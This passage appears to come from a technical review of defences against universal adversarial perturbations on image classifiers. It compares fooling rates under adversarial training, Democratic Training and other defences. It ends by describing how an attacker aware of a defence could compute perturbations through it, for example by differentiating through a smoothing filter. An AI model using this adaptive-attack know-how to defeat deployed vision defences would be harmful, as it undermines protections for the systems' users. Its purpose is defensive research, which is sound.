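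The hybrid's fooling rate is lower in all six comparisons, but the perturbations still change at least a quarter of its predicted labels. These are all transfer rates, because the gradient through the scattering transform is hard to obtain. The hybrid's white-box rate could be much higher.

### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training changes a network's weights without changing its design. At each training step, the owner computes a perturbation that makes the current network more likely to be wrong, adds it to the training images, and adjusts the weights so that the network still gives the right labels. A network trained against quickly computed perturbations of its own can remain vulnerable to perturbations computed on other networks, so ensemble adversarial training also includes perturbations from several other networks.

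Lee and colleagues tested two networks trained in this way, again with patterns from ResNet-152. PSP-UAP changed 19.8% of labels on Inception-v3 and 13.1% on Inception-ResNet-v2, and TRM-UAP changed 17.0% and 11.5%. These are the lowest rates for any defence tested against the newer data-free methods.

These rates are better compared with those on an ordinary Inception-v3 than with PSP-UAP's white-box rate of 85.65%, because the pattern was made on a different network. PSP-UAP patterns from ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v3 change 42 to 51% of the ordinary Inception-v3's labels, so the special training probably cuts the rate by somewhat more than half. There is no noise control for the two specially trained networks, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 13 to 20% random noise alone would cause.

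Adversarial training could plausibly make patterns that raise activations less effective. The search for these patterns relies on filters that respond strongly to faint patterns, and adversarial training penalizes such responses whenever they lead to a wrong label. But it does not penalize large activations themselves, and nobody seems to have measured whether GD-UAP patterns raise activations less in adversarially trained networks.

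In the tests by Borkar and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-152 scored between 77.5 and 77.8% against four quite different universal attacks. The scores varied so little that the attacks probably had hardly any effect, and most of the missing 22% was probably accuracy the network had already lost on clean images through adversarial training.

### Recent defences

In 2025, Sun and colleagues compared their defence, Democratic Training, with several others. They tested patterns that were made using real images and designed to make networks predict a chosen label. Without any defence, the patterns succeeded on about 77% of images. The table gives averages over six networks.

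| Defence | Attack success | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning, no chosen label | 45.5% | −16.8 points |
| Fine-tuning on ten known patterns | 22.3% | 0 |
| TRADES (a form of adversarial training) | 2.2% | −11.0 |
| DensePure (repeated denoising and a vote) | 1.0% | −12.1 |
| Limiting the size of deep features | 55.9% | −7.3 |
| Corrected activations | 1.1% | −2.2 |
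| Democratic Training | under 3% | about −2 |

Limiting the size of deep features worked worst here, but these patterns were built to produce a label. The result could be different for GD-UAP, which maximizes activations and so seems a natural target for this defence. Researchers proposing defences in 2025 and 2026 do not appear to have tested them on patterns that raise activations, so the evidence on such patterns comes almost entirely from older defences.

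### Attackers who know about the defence

In every test of a data-free pattern above, the attacker computed the pattern on an undefended network. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that, unless the PRN's owner keeps it secret, an attacker can mount stronger attacks by computing gradients through the PRN and the classifier together.

Borkar and colleagues tried this on CaffeNet with the 2016 method and training images. The attack reached a fooling rate of 87% against the PRN, compared with 90% with no defence, so nearly all of the protection disappeared. It reached at most 42% against corrected activations, after the defenders had trained further on patterns aimed at their own defence. When Sun and colleagues recomputed their targeted patterns on networks repaired by Democratic Training, the success rate rose to 23.6% on average and to 40.9% on the weakest network.

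A data-free attacker could adapt in the same way by applying the filter during the search. If g is the filter and d a stand-in image, the search would raise the activations for g(d + δ) instead of d + δ. This is easy for Gaussian smoothing, which has a simple gradient. JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient, so the attacker would need a smooth approximation of it. An attacker who knows about the filter can always use the ordinary pattern instead, so they could achieve at least the 21.50% fooling rate that remains on GoogLeNet with the bilateral filter.
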